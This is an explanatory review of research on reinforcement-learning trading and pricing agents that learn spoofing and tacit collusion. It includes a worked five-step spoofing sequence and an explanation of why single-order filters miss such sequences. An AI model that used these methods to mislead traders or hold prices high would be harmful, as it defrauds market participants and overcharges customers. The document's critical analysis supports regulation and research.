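# Reinforcement-Learning Agents That Learn Spoofing and Tacit Collusion in Markets

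## Order books, price competition and learning from reward

In reinforcement learning, a software agent tries actions and learns to prefer those that bring more reward over time. This suits markets well because profit can serve as the reward. A trading agent can place and cancel orders and add up its gains, and a pricing agent can set a price each day and add up its sales. In both settings, researchers have found agents behaving in ways that regulators punish, or at least worry about, in people. Some trading agents have learned spoofing, which means placing orders with the intent to cancel them before they trade, so that others misread supply or demand. Some pricing agents have learned to keep prices high without exchanging any messages. Economists call this tacit collusion when each seller keeps its price high because it expects its rivals to respond if it undercuts them.

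The programmers had asked the agents only to make a profit. Most of the evidence comes from mathematical models and simulated markets. To judge it, readers need to know a little about two kinds of market and one learning algorithm.

### The limit order book, and how a spoofer uses it

A modern stock exchange typically keeps a limit order book, the public list of unfilled offers to buy and sell at stated prices. An offer to buy is a bid and an offer to sell is an ask. Here is a small book for an invented share:

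| Side | Price | Shares on offer |
|---|---|---|
| Ask | $10.03 | 400 |
| Ask (best) | $10.02 | 300 |
| Bid (best) | $10.00 | 200 |
| Bid | $9.99 | 500 |

The best bid is the highest price anyone currently offers to pay, and the best ask is the lowest price at which anyone offers to sell. The spread is the difference between them. If the best bid is $10.00 and the best ask is $10.02, the spread is two cents, and people usually quote the midpoint, $10.01, as "the price".

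Every line in the table consists of limit orders, which are instructions to trade at a stated price or better. They stay in the book until someone accepts them or their owner cancels them. A market order has no stated price and trades at once against the best offers available. A market order to buy 400 shares would take the 300 at $10.02 and another 100 at $10.03, raising the best ask to $10.03. *Latency and liquidity provision in a limit order book* (2015) describes the choice between the two as a trade-off, in which a market order is certain to trade but never gets a price better than the best quote, while a limit order may get a better price but may never trade. Some traders, called market makers, keep offers open on both sides of the book and earn the gap between the two prices.

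An order can also trade in part immediately and leave the rest in the book. *Empirical Limitations on High Frequency Trading Profitability* (2010) gives an example in which a buy order for 2,000 Microsoft shares arrives with a limit of $24.08, above the best ask. It trades immediately with the sell orders available at or below that limit, and the remaining 300 shares stay in the book as the new best bid. The trader can cancel those 300 at any time before they trade. Cancelling is not suspicious in itself, since a trader whose view of the price has changed has good reason to withdraw an old order.

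Suppose now that a trader wants to sell 200 of the invented shares for more than the $10.00 on offer. Byrd (2022), in *Learning Not to Spoof*, sets out the manoeuvre in five steps, which look like this with numbers from the table:

1. The trader buys the 200 shares, or already owns them.
2. The trader places bids for 1,800 shares at $9.99, just under the best bid. The book now shows 2,500 shares wanted and 700 for sale.
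3. The trader waits. Others take the new bids for real demand, and some of them bid $10.01 to get ahead of it.
4. The trader moves the 1,800-share bid up to $10.00, near enough to the best bid to keep up the impression and far enough behind it that nobody sells into it.
5. The trader sells the 200 shares at $10.01 and cancels the 1,800-share bid.

The gain is a cent a share, or two dollars in all, so making much money this way takes large, repeated trades. Spoofing works because other traders draw conclusions from the order book. Cartea, Jaimungal and Wang (2020) explain in *Spoofing and Price Manipulation in Order-Driven Markets* that traders interpret one-sided pressure as a shift in the number of investors who want to buy or sell, and the price moves accordingly. The spoofer in their model targets one statistic, the volume imbalance, which is the volume at the best bid minus the volume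 at the best ask, divided by their sum. In the table it is (200 − 300)/500, or −0.2. If the trader had placed the 1,800 shares at the best bid, it would have jumped to about 0.74. Bids a cent lower don't change the imbalance, so they influence only traders who look further down the book. They are also safer because a large seller is less likely to fill them and leave the spoofer owning 1,800 unwanted shares.

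Any trader might place the individual orders used in spoofing. American law defines spoofing by the intent to cancel an order before execution.

### Two sellers and the price between them

The pricing studies use a simpler market, known as Bertrand competition, in which two firms selling similar goods set their prices at the same time and customers tend to choose the cheaper one. For example, suppose each firm can charge either a low price or a high one. Each earns 4 if both charge the low price and 6 if both charge the high price. If one undercuts the other, it earns 9 and its rival earns 1.

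The competitive price is the price at which no seller gains by changing its own price in a single round (the one-shot Nash equilibrium). In this example it is the low price, because a firm that raises its price alone falls from 4 to 1. The high price is not competitive, because either firm could go from 6 to 9 by cutting its price. A single owner of both firms would choose the high price, which makes it the monopoly price, because it brings in 12 in total, compared with 10 when one firm undercuts and 8 when both charge the low price. Any price above the competitive price is called supracompetitive. Research models let sellers choose from more prices. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020), whose experiment much of the later literature copies or disputes, gave each seller fifteen prices, from a little below the competitive price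 to a little above the monopoly price.

Firms cannot sustain the high price in a single round, but they can over repeated rounds if they see what happened before. A firm that undercuts today earns 9 instead of 6, but its rival may drop to the low price tomorrow, and then both earn 4 for as long as the price war lasts. A firm that expects this, and cares enough about later rounds, keeps its price high. Its rival reasons the same way, so they need no meeting or promise. Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* describes the result as high prices backed by the mutual threat of a price war.

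A firm that cannot observe past prices cannot retaliate when a rival undercuts it, and the threat of retaliation does not deter a firm that gives later profits no weight. Calvano and colleagues therefore reserve the word "collusion" for a reward-punishment strategy, not for high prices alone. Such a strategy keeps prices high, cuts them after a rival undercuts, and later returns to the high price.

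The caution seems justified, because prices can rise without threats. Quanta Magazine reports work by the computer scientists Natalie Collina, Eshwar Arunachaleswaran, Aaron Roth and two colleagues on a seller that draws its price at random each round from fixed probabilities, weighted towards very high prices. The seller never reacts to its competitor, so it cannot make threats. It can still induce a competitor's well-behaved learning algorithm to raise its price, and neither party would earn more by switching to a different algorithm.

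### What the agent computes

The standard mathematical model for reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions and a fixed probability rule. In each period, the agent observes the state s and picks an action a. The rule then gives the probability of each reward r and next state s′ based on s and a alone. Earlier history matters only to the extent that the current state records it. For a pricing agent, the state might be the two prices from the previous round, the action its new price and the reward its profit. For a trading agent, the state might be whether it holds shares and whether it has orders waiting.

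The agent tries to maximise the sum of its rewards over time, with later rewards reduced by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. A reward one round away is multiplied by γ, a reward two rounds away by γ², and so on. If γ = 0, only the present round counts. With γ = 0.9, a steady profit of 4 per round has a discounted total of 4/(1 − 0.9) = 40.

Q-learning, the method in most of these studies, keeps a table with one entry Q(s, a) for each action in each state. The entry estimates the long-run reward from taking that action now and choosing as well as possible afterwards. The agent starts with arbitrary numbers and, after every step, corrects the one entry it has just used. Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning*, the field's standard textbook, give the correction as

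Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

where the maximum runs over all actions a′ available in the next state. The bracket holds the difference between what the step now suggests the action is worth and what the table said before. The learning rate α decides how far the entry moves towards the new figure.

In the two-firm example with α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, both firms charged the high price last round, and the agent's table entry for undercutting in that state is 55. The agent undercuts and earns 9. In the new state, where the agent charged the low price and its rival the high one, the best entry is 40, because a price war usually followed in earlier rounds. The updated estimate is therefore 9 + 0.9 × 40 = 45. This is 10 less than the old entry, so the entry drops by a tenth of the gap, from 55 to 54. The agent now rates undercutting lower than before, even though it has just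 made the largest profit the game offers. With γ = 0, the estimate would be 9 for undercutting and 6 for staying high, so undercutting would have the higher value.

The agent learns about an action only by taking it, so it has to explore, which means sometimes trying actions that do not currently look best. The simplest method is ε-greedy choice, in which the agent picks at random with probability ε and otherwise takes the action with the highest entry in its table. Boltzmann exploration gives every action some chance and better-looking actions a larger one. Sutton and Barto note that Q-learning converges to the correct table if every state–action pair keeps receiving updates and the learning rates meet some technical conditions. Convergence can take a very long time. With two sellers, fifteen prices and a memory of one round, the table in Calvano and colleagues' baseline has 3,375 entries,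 and the agent updates one of them per round.

It is unclear how closely Q-learning resembles the software firms use to set prices. Calvano and colleagues chose it partly because it has only a few parameters, each with a clear economic meaning, and they acknowledge that little is known about the programs firms run. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) goes further, finding little evidence that Q-learning is important or widespread in pricing.

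The convergence result also assumes that the probability rule stays fixed, but the rule changes when two learners share a market. In the worked example, the agent earned 9 because its rival still charged the high price. If the rival's table later changes so that it also cuts its price in that state, the same action earns the agent 4. The agent's old entry then averages in rewards from behavior the rival has abandoned, and the rival's entries go out of date in the same way when the agent changes its prices. Exploration adds to the problem because each seller's random prices are noise in the other's data. Calvano and colleagues point out that, for this reason, nobody can guarantee in advance that several Q-learners will converge, or that the strategies they converge to will be best responses to each other. Researchers have to run the simulation and check afterwards. Byrd's simulated stock market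 avoids this problem because it contains only one learner, and the other traders follow hand-written rules.

### What "learned to manipulate" can mean

Several quite different findings go by the phrase "the agent learned to manipulate the market", and they deserve different amounts of alarm.

Some models include manipulation as a ready-made action. In the model by Cartea and colleagues, an investor can place spoof orders as well as honest sell orders, and weighs the gain from spoofing against an expected fine. This investor solves an optimisation problem and does not learn, but a learner in the same position could discover only that the spoofing option is profitable. *Learning Unfair Trading* (Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard, 2015) is similar in spirit, and models spoofing as a Markov decision process to find out what encourages traders to do it. Such work helps explain the incentives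 to spoof but provides much less evidence about whether an agent would discover spoofing unaided.

No single action in Byrd's experiment is manipulative. The agent can buy at the going price, bid slightly below it, sell, cancel, refresh a bid, or do nothing. Whether it spoofs depends on the order of these actions. In Byrd's eight-move example, an agent that buys, places three bids, sells, and then cancels the three bids looks like it is spoofing, because it sells while the false demand is visible. If it makes the same eight moves in a different order, so that it sells while it has no bids in the book, the sequence no longer looks suspicious. A filter that inspects each order separately would pass both sequences. The "refresh a bid" action shortens the search somewhat, because it performs the fourth step of the spoofing sequence in a single action, but the agent still has to learn the full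 sequence with profit as its only feedback.

With pricing agents there may be no incriminating sequence of actions either. Each agent can only set a price, and the objectionable behavior is a pattern that two or more of them settle into together. Researchers disagree about what sustains this pattern. Calvano and colleagues found that their agents punished undercutting and then gradually returned to high prices. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) analyses Q-learning sellers whose prices lock in once experimentation ends. In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) reproduced the high prices and the apparent retaliation, then tested the trained agents with learning switched off. They concluded that collusion survives because the agents never try deviating, even where deviating would be profitable. If that is right, saying that the agents "learned to collude"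 attributes to them a strategy they do not have, although customers still pay the high prices.

All of these tasks are bounded, with a fixed objective, action set, duration and resources. A pricing agent, for example, only picks one of fifteen numbers. Narrow textbook tasks usually have a fixed environment too. In one of Sutton and Barto's exercises, an agent learns to walk along a cliff that stays in the same place whatever the agent does. In a market, what an action earns depends on what other participants believe and do. A bid for 1,800 shares moves no prices if every other trader ignores the order book, and a high price earns 6 or 1 depending on what the competing firm charges. The update rule has no term for other participants' beliefs, which affect learning only through the reward and the next state. By learning which actions raise its reward, an agent may therefore learn which actions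 mislead a trader or keep a competitor's price up.

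## Mathematical models of when a profit-maximising algorithm manipulates prices

If manipulation is the most profitable strategy in a market, an algorithm that learns to maximise profit should end up manipulating. The strength of this argument depends on what the modeller builds in. The model by Cartea, Jaimungal and Wang includes spoofing as a ready-made action, so it does not show whether an algorithm would learn to spoof by combining ordinary orders.

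Two later papers leave the manipulative action out of their models. *Spoofing Order Books with Learning Algorithms* (Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas, 2023) derives conditions under which a market maker's best strategy includes spoofing. *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* (Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo, 2026) studies a trader whose own purchases push up the price at which it later sells.

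### Why a lopsided book is worth creating

Cartea and colleagues classify order books by the volume imbalance between the best bid and the best ask. A book is buy-heavy if the imbalance is above 1/3, sell-heavy if it is below −1/3, and neutral in between. A book with 100 shares on each side has an imbalance of zero. If a trader adds 400 shares to the best bid, the imbalance becomes (500 − 100)/600, or 0.67, and the book is buy-heavy. Adding any more than 100 shares would have been enough, because a book is buy-heavy once the bid volume is more than twice the ask volume. At the average volumes in their Nasdaq data, about 125 extra shares would make Microsoft's book buy-heavy, and about 3,700 would do so for Intel's.

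Other traders behave very differently in the three regimes. These are the figures for Apple on Nasdaq in April 2023:

| Book | Market buy orders per second | Market sell orders per second | Chance that a sell limit order fills within a second | Chance that a buy limit order fills within a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sell-heavy | 0.060 | 0.606 | 10.5% | 22.0% |
| Neutral | 0.176 | 0.179 | 12.9% | 15.0% |
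| Buy-heavy | 0.525 | 0.058 | 19.1% | 11.8% |

A trader who offers a share at the best ask has to wait for a market buy order. These orders arrive three times as often in a buy-heavy book as in a neutral one, so a seller benefits if the book looks buy-heavy. The last two columns are estimates, which Cartea and colleagues made by placing hypothetical one-share orders at the back of the queue in the recorded data and checking whether later trades would have reached them.

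The strength of the effect varies by stock. In Cisco, the chance of selling within one second rises from 0.9% in a sell-heavy book to 3.8% in a buy-heavy one, while in Tesla it rises only from 26% to 32%. The paper also argues that more shares change hands in the direction of the tilt, even though the orders are smaller. Multiplying the paper's arrival rates by its average order sizes confirms this for Apple but gives the opposite result for Microsoft and Tesla. The model does not depend on this claim, because it uses only the fill probabilities.

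In the earlier example of spoofing, other traders raised their bids and the spoofer sold at the higher price. In this model, the spoofer's orders do not move prices. They improve the spoofer's chance of selling at the ask instead of giving up the spread by selling at the bid.

### The market maker's choices

At each step, the market maker in the model observes the regime of the book and its own inventory, which is negative if it has sold shares it does not own. It then chooses one of seven actions. It can place a limit order for one unit on either side, place a large limit order on either side, buy or sell one unit with a market order, or do nothing. Unfilled limit orders expire before the next step.

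The reward for a step is

change in wealth − λq²

where q is the inventory after the step and λ, the inventory aversion, sets how much the market maker dislikes holding a position. Wealth is cash plus the inventory valued at the midpoint. A limit order that fills therefore earns half the spread, and a market order costs half the spread. With a one-cent spread, each fill is worth half a cent. At λ = 0.0001, a holding of four shares costs 0.16 cents per step, about a third of the gain from one fill. At λ = 0.00001 it costs a tenth of that. The market maker maximises the expected discounted sum of these rewards.

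Cartea and colleagues assume that at most one unit of a large order trades, so large and small limit orders on the same side earn the same expected reward in the current step. The only difference is that a large bid makes the book buy-heavy at the next step, and a large ask makes it sell-heavy. An algorithm that prefers the large order must therefore do so for its effect on the book. However, the action set somewhat favours manipulation, because it includes a large order that expires automatically and carries little risk of a large unwanted purchase.

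A market maker that holds some shares keeps bidding for more if λ is close to zero, since every fill earns half the spread and it gives the extra risk almost no weight. As λ rises, the best action changes from a small bid to a large bid, then to a large ask, a small ask, and finally a market order to sell. Spoofing here means placing a large bid at one step and a sell limit order at the next. Spoofing is optimal when λ is low enough for the large bid to be best before the tilt and high enough for selling to be best after it.

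Cartea and colleagues prove that such values of λ exist if the fill probabilities meet these conditions:

- A sell order is most likely to fill in a buy-heavy book and least likely in a sell-heavy one, and the reverse holds for a buy order.
- In a buy-heavy book, a sell order is more likely to fill than a buy order.
- In a sell-heavy book, a buy order is more likely to fill than a sell order.

The result covers a market maker that holds shares in a sell-heavy book and one that is short in a buy-heavy book. In a neutral book, it guarantees that spoofing is optimal for at least one of the two. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so spoofing may also be optimal when they are not met. They do not determine how wide the range of λ is, and the paper does not estimate λ for any real firm.

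In his doctoral thesis, *Information-based models in centralised and decentralised exchanges*, García Arenas (2025) presents a later version of the model and weakens one step. Two neighbouring thresholds of λ may coincide, and the action between them is then never optimal. The market order is the only action certain to be optimal for some values of λ, namely those that are large enough. García Arenas still concludes that algorithms will learn to manipulate Nasdaq's order book for a range of λ.

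### Two reasons to place the large bid

In the usual account of spoofing, the spoofer hopes that nobody accepts the large order. To test this in their model, Cartea and colleagues compared the market maker's expected future reward when the large bid fills and when it does not, for a market maker holding two shares in a sell-heavy book, at five-second steps.

For Cisco, whether the market maker wants the bid to fill depends on λ. A more risk-averse market maker prefers that the bid not fill, because it wants to get its inventory back to zero and is using the bid only to help it sell. A more risk-tolerant one prefers a fill, because it can then sell the new share quickly into the tilted book and earn the spread on both trades. For Amazon, whenever spoofing is optimal, the market maker prefers a fill for the second reason.

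The fill probabilities may explain this. Placing the large bid uses up a step in which the market maker could have tried to sell. If the book would otherwise stay sell-heavy, two ordinary attempts to sell Amazon stock have a 66% chance of at least one success, compared with 57% for a large bid followed by one attempt, so spoofing is a poor way to reduce inventory. For Cisco, under the same condition, spoofing raises the chance from 13% to 18%.

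This finding led Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas to change their terms. Their slides from the following year, *Spoofing and Manipulating Order Books with Learning Algorithms* (2024), use "manipulation" for the whole pattern and "spoofing" only when the trader prefers the large order not to fill. By this definition, the Amazon market maker manipulates the book but does not spoof, so a rule that defines spoofing by the intent to cancel could miss it.

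A narrower spread weakens both motives. In the paper, spoofing can be optimal only up to a value of λ that is proportional to the spread, so this limit falls to zero as the spread does. With no spread, a market order gets the same price as a limit order and is certain to trade, and a round trip earns nothing. There may be little room to narrow spreads in practice, because Cisco's average spread was already almost exactly one tick, the smallest price step the exchange allows.

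### What the Nasdaq test establishes

Cartea and colleagues checked the conditions for Apple, Amazon, Cisco, Intel, Microsoft and Tesla, at time steps of five seconds, one second and half a second. They report that the conditions hold in all 18 cases, but their table contains one trivial exception. A Tesla bid should fill more often in a neutral book than in a buy-heavy one, but it fills 26.60% of the time in the neutral book and 26.61% in the buy-heavy one.

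This is good evidence that order books respond to imbalance in the way the model requires. It is weaker evidence that spoofing would work, because the figures describe imbalances that arose in ordinary trading, and the model assumes that an imbalance created by spoof orders produces the same response.

The imbalance also has to outlast the order that created it. In the example with 400 extra shares, it returns to zero when the bid expires, unless other traders have added bids in the meantime. Cartea and colleagues argue that other traders will have added bids. For every stock except Tesla, their figures show more shares in new bids than in new asks when the book is buy-heavy. They also say that traders react to a large order with a delay, so the response carries over into the next step.

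The paper then relaxes the assumption that a large order always tilts the book. For most of the stocks, the theorem still holds if the order's failure rate stays below a limit, which is between 20% and 50% depending on the stock. For Cisco and Intel, the limit is only 4% to 20%, depending on the length of the step. The theorem is therefore fragile for Cisco, the stock in which the classic motive for spoofing appeared.

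García Arenas reports that manipulation can still arise when the price has a trend, when traders can use several price levels, and when more than one unit of the large order can fill. Neither version includes a fine for spoofing, and the other traders never learn to distrust large bids.

### Two market makers with learning algorithms

Cartea and colleagues also put two market makers in the same book, one with λ = 0.0001 and one with λ = 0.00001. If only one of them places a large order, or both place one on the same side, the book tilts toward that side. Large orders on opposite sides cancel out. Neither market maker sees the other's inventory, and the model ignores competition between their orders.

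In the first experiment, each market maker used the strategy that was optimal for it alone. Both started with no inventory and traded Amazon stock in half-second steps. When each was alone in the market, the more risk-averse one spoofed about 27 times in 50 steps and the other about 15 times. When they traded together, the counts rose to 31 and 33, respectively. Each could sell or buy into tilts that the other had created.

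In the second experiment, the two market makers continued Q-learning while they traded. The counts became 21 and 32. When both started with four shares, the more risk-averse market maker almost stopped spoofing, with about one sequence in 50 steps, while the other still carried out 15. The paper interprets this as coordination, in which one market maker lets the other create the tilt and then uses it.

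The evidence for coordination is at most suggestive. Large orders on opposite sides were already rare before the second round of learning, occurring in under 5% of cases where a market maker used a large order in Amazon or Cisco. They became slightly more common afterwards in the runs that started with no inventory. The two learners began from a precomputed solution that included spoofing, so the experiment shows how two spoofers adapt to each other but not whether either would have discovered spoofing from scratch.

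### Buying in order to push the price up

The trader in Tsaknaki and colleagues' model makes money through price impact, the change in price that a trade causes, and places no misleading orders. A purchase of size v permanently raises the market price by θv^δ, and a sale of the same size lowers it by the same amount. This permanent impact is proportional to trade size if δ = 1. If δ is below 1, small trades move the price more per share than large ones. The trader also pays κv per share above the current price when buying and receives κv per share below it when selling, but this temporary impact disappears after the trade.

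Under some impact rules, a trader can profit from its own effect on the price. A dynamic arbitrage is a series of trades that starts and ends with no shares and has a positive expected profit. Suppose the trader makes n purchases of size a and then sells all na shares at once. The formula in the paper gives an expected gain of

n(n + 1)a² [θa^(δ−1)/2 − κ]

With n = 4, a = 0.01, κ = 3θ and δ = 0.5, each purchase raises the price by θ√0.01, or 0.1θ. Sizes are in large blocks, so 0.01 might be 100 shares. The trader buys at an average of 0.15θ above the starting price and pays another 0.03θ in temporary impact, for a total of 0.18θ. When it sells, the price is 0.4θ above the start, and temporary impact reduces this by 0.12θ to 0.28θ. The trader gains 0.1θ per block on 0.04 blocks, or 0.004θ.

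With δ = 1 and everything else the same, each purchase raises the price by only 0.01θ. The trader buys at an average of 0.045θ above the starting price, sells at 0.08θ below it, and loses 0.005θ.

When δ = 1, the bracketed term equals θ/2 − κ for any trade size, so the round trip loses money whenever κ is more than half of θ. When δ is below 1, a^(δ−1) grows without limit as a shrinks, so sufficiently small purchases are always profitable. For example, with δ = 0.5 and κ = 3θ, purchases smaller than about 0.028 are profitable.

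The two papers use the word "manipulation" for different mechanisms. In the order-book model, the trader profits because other traders infer something from an order that mostly does not trade. In the impact model, every order trades, and a formula represents other traders' reactions, so there is nobody to mislead. The profit exists only if that formula is right. Tsaknaki and colleagues cite strong evidence that the immediate impact of individual trades grows less than proportionally with size. Their model, however, further assumes that permanent impact grows this way and that temporary impact is proportional to size.

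### How a learning agent did in the impact model

Tsaknaki and colleagues then trained an agent in this market, with δ = 0.1 and κ = 3θ. The agent had 21 trades, and a rule forced it to sell or buy back everything at the end. Because it could trade any amount up to a limit, it could not use a table of actions as in basic Q-learning. Instead, it used two neural networks, one to choose each trade and one to estimate that trade's long-run reward. It observed its inventory, the time and the price, and trained for 500 episodes.

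The competing model-based method assumed the correct form of the impact rule, estimated θ, κ and δ from 500 or 5,000 simulated orders, and computed the best trades from those estimates. The table gives the average final cash over 1,000 test runs, in ten-thousandths of a unit, along with the result for an optimiser given the true parameters.

| Volatility | Learning agent | Model-based, 500 orders | Model-based, 5,000 orders | True parameters |
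|---|---|---|---|---|
| High (0.0168) | 11 | −5,942 | −4,082 | 48 |
| Intermediate (0.003) | 5 | −2,562 | 1 | 25 |
| Low (0.002) | 5 | −1,071 | 13 | 23 |

At high volatility, no method made a statistically significant profit, even with the true parameters. At intermediate volatility, the agent made a small but significant profit and beat both model-based versions. Random price moves had distorted the parameter estimates. The estimate of δ from 500 orders was 0.79, while the true value was 0.1. At low volatility, the agent again made a significant profit, but the model-based version with 5,000 orders did better.

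The high-volatility case is the most realistic of the three because its volatility is derived from Microsoft's share price in 2018. The settings in which the agent succeeded have less than a fifth of that volatility. Also, the model-based method's results are averaged over 100 repetitions of the whole procedure, while the agent's come from one set of test runs, so it is hard to know how much the agent's result depends on a lucky training run.

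The reward raises a more serious doubt about what the agent learned. For each trade, the agent received the price times the amount bought, minus a cost for temporary impact, so buying increased the reward even though it costs money. The trained agent bought for 20 steps and then made the sale that the rules required. The paper explains the buying by showing that a positive trade maximises the reward for a single step, an argument that does not involve permanent impact. With the sign reversed so that the reward matched the actual cash flow, the agent sold first. In this market, building up a position in either direction and then unwinding it can be profitable. The agent did find a profitable pattern, but the reward and the closing rule may account for much of its behaviour.

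### From the best strategy to a learned one

Cartea and colleagues state that their conclusion assumes an algorithm that learns an optimal strategy. They consider this a mild assumption because Q-learning and other standard methods have convergence proofs. The logic is sound for a single learner in a market with fixed responses. If the conditions hold and λ is in the right range, a learner that reaches the optimum will spoof regardless of how its programmers designed it, which is a more general result than a simulation of one particular agent can provide.

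A learner may not find the profit-maximising strategy in a useful amount of time, because the differences in expected reward are small. In the paper's Amazon example with λ = 0.00001, the expected future reward is between roughly 6.3 and 6.7 cents in every state plotted. A one-tick price move changes the value of a single share by a whole cent, so a learner would need a great many trials to tell a slightly better action from a lucky one.

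Cartea and colleagues expect firms to do most of their training offline because experiments in a live market cost money. What the algorithm learns then depends on the simulator. If the simulator replays historical orders and nobody in it reacts to the algorithm, a large bid brings no advantage, so the algorithm has no incentive to spoof. A simulator that accurately reproduces the market's reaction to order imbalance also reproduces that incentive.

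A learner can also manipulate prices without reaching the optimum. At intermediate and low volatility, Tsaknaki and colleagues' agent earned only about a fifth as much as the optimiser given the true parameters, but its trades still formed a profitable manipulation. Byrd's simulated trader also had no precomputed solution to start from.

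## Simulated order books in which trading agents learned to spoof

Simulations of spoofing differ in how much of the manipulation the designer supplies. In some, the designer programs the spoofer's entire strategy. In others, the agent sets one price within a spoofing scheme or has to build the scheme from ordinary orders. The other traders also differ, and some never use the order book.

### How a fake bid misleads a trader

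Wang, Hoang and colleagues (2021), in *Spoofing the Limit Order Book*, simulated a market with 28 or 65 ordinary traders and one spoofer. The security's underlying value moves randomly but tends to return to 100,000. About every 200 time steps, each trader gets a noisy reading of this value, withdraws its old order and places a new one to buy or sell a single unit. The traders also differ in how much they want to hold the security, which gives them a reason to trade.

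Some of them follow a "zero-intelligence" strategy. They work out what a unit is worth to them, add or subtract a random profit margin, and learn nothing from the orders other traders have placed. Others use heuristic belief learning, which estimates from recent orders how likely a bid at each price is to fill. For a bid at price P, the estimate is

f(P) = [B(P) + A(P)] / [B(P) + A(P) + R(P)]

where B(P) is the number of bids at P or lower that traded, A(P) is the number of asks at P or lower, and R(P) is the number of bids at P or higher that failed to trade. If a lower bid filled, a bid at P would probably have filled too, and if a higher bid failed, it would probably have failed. A trader who values a unit at v then chooses the price that maximises (v − P) × f(P), its gain from a trade times the estimated chance of getting one.

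Suppose v is 108, the best bid is 100, and the trader is choosing between bids of 97 and 101. Its memory holds six orders in favour of 97 and four against, so the expected gain is 11 × 0.6 = 6.6. For 101 the counts are nine and one, and the expected gain is 7 × 0.9 = 6.3, so the trader bids 97.

Now the spoofer bids for 200 units at 99. Once this order has stood unfilled for 200 steps, it counts as 200 failed bids. The estimated chance that a bid of 97 will succeed drops to 6/210, or about 3%, and its expected gain drops to 0.3. The figures for 101 stay the same because the fake bid is below that price, so the trader bids 101. After only 20 steps, each unit of the fake order counts as a tenth of a failed bid, and the expected gain from bidding 97 is already down to 2.2.

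The new bid of 101 becomes the best bid, the spoofer moves its order up to 100, and the next buyer faces the same distortion at a higher price. *The Effect of Liquidity on the Spoofability of Financial Markets* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which uses the same kinds of trader, attributes the higher bids to the fake order making low bids look unlikely to be filled. This fits the formula better than Wang and colleagues' description of the misled traders as believing the security is worth more, because v depends only on a trader's own readings and preferences.

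Wang and colleagues measured the effect of spoofing by running 20,000 pairs of simulations for each setting, one with the spoofer and one without. The traders in both runs of a pair arrived at the same times with the same preferences, so any difference came from the fake bids. Prices rose in every setting that included belief-learning traders, and the rise was larger with 28 traders than with 65. Prices tended to keep climbing when most traders were belief learners, because each trader treated earlier inflated bids as evidence, but the effect faded when most were zero-intelligence traders.

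A second experiment tested whether the spoofer could make money from the rise. The spoofer bought a unit when the price was below 100,000, either spoofed or waited for 1,000 steps, and then sold when it found a bid above 100,000.

| Market | Change in belief learners' total gains | Change in zero-intelligence traders' total gains | Manipulator's profit if it only waits | Manipulator's profit if it spoofs |
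|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 traders | −184 | +19 | 201.8 | 206.1 |
| 65 traders | −238 | +40 | 46.3 | 50.5 |

The zero-intelligence traders gained because misled buyers paid them more. These effects are small. The belief learners lost about 1% of the gains that trading could produce in the smaller market and about 0.5% in the larger one. Spoofing raised the manipulator's profit by about 2% in the smaller market and 9% in the larger one. Both increases are statistically significant, but most of the manipulator's profit came from buying low and selling high in a market whose price tends to return to its average. A large profit for an agent that spoofs is therefore weak evidence that spoofing is profitable, unless the experiment also shows what the agent would earn without the fake orders.

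### Experiments with a ready-made spoof

That spoofer does not learn. Martínez-Miranda and colleagues let their agent choose between honest actions and ready-made manipulative ones. The agent moves around a small grid in which each square represents a different holding of two contracts, and the target square represents the largest holding. An obstacle on one square represents a contract that is hard to buy because too few people are trading it. An honest purchase runs into the obstacle, while a "manipulative buy" moves it out of the way.

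The paper uses value iteration to calculate the best action in each square from full knowledge of the rewards and transition probabilities, so the agent does not experiment. When honest and manipulative actions cost the same, spoofing is among the best actions in most squares. From one square, a spoofer reaches the target in two steps, while an honest trader needs four.

When the cost of every manipulative action rises from 1 to 4.53, only honest actions remain optimal. The higher figure appears to be the break-even point. With the paper's discount factor of 0.95, reaching the target is worth 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20 if the agent keeps collecting the target's reward of 1 at every step after it arrives. From the square just mentioned, the two-step route with one spoof is then worth 12.57 and the honest route 12.58. Making manipulation unreliable worked less well, since some manipulative actions were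 still optimal even when manipulation shifted the obstacle only one time in ten. The model shows how large a fine must be to cancel a given advantage from manipulation, but the size of that advantage is the modeller's assumption.

Gu and colleagues used proximal policy optimisation, a standard neural-network learning method, to train a spoofer in a simulated market with 12 belief learners, 12 zero-intelligence traders and a market maker. Each time the spoofer arrives, it automatically bids for 200 units just below the best bid and offers one unit for sale. The algorithm sets only the sale price, between 1 and 200 ticks above the security's estimated value. It trained on 2,500 simulated trading periods. They compared this spoofer with one that always sold at one tick above the estimated value and another that used the best fixed margin from a search over many simulations.

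The spoofers' profits depended on liquidity, meaning how easily others could trade without moving the price. Gu and colleagues varied liquidity by changing how close the market maker's offers were to the security's value and to each other. All three spoofers made money in all nine settings. The learned and searched spoofers did much better than the simple one in illiquid markets, where they pushed prices up and cost the belief learners the most. The best fixed margin was 10 ticks in the most liquid market, where the spoofer made many sales at a small profit, and 140 ticks in the least liquid, where it made fewer sales at a large profit.

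A market maker with many offers near the security's value weakens the spoof in two ways. Its low asks count as evidence that low bids can fill, which offsets the fake bid in the formula above. They also compete with the spoofer's own ask, so a buyer misled into bidding higher often buys from the market maker instead.

In the most liquid market, a spoofer that arrived about every 50 steps earned 34.5% more than one that arrived about every 167 steps. In the least liquid market, it earned 12.6% more. The slower spoofer sold less, and more of its fake bids traded by accident.

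Every choice available to the learning algorithm in this experiment included a spoof, so the algorithm learned how to price a sale during a spoof but could not have discovered spoofing itself. The paper doesn't report what the same seller would have earned without the fake bid, so the spoofer's profit overstates the gain from spoofing by an unknown amount.

### An agent with only ordinary orders

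Byrd's agent had to put the scheme together itself. Its simulated stock market contained 500 zero-intelligence traders and 500 value traders, who compare the market price with their own estimate of what the share is worth. The potential victims were ten high-frequency traders who predict short-term price moves from the order book. The agent's messages took 33 nanoseconds to reach the exchange, while theirs took 21 to 399 microseconds, at least 600 times as long.

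The agent chose among the six ordinary actions described earlier. It observed up to seven yes-or-no conditions:

- whether it holds shares
- whether it bought them at a good price
- whether it could buy at a good price now
- whether selling now would reach its profit target
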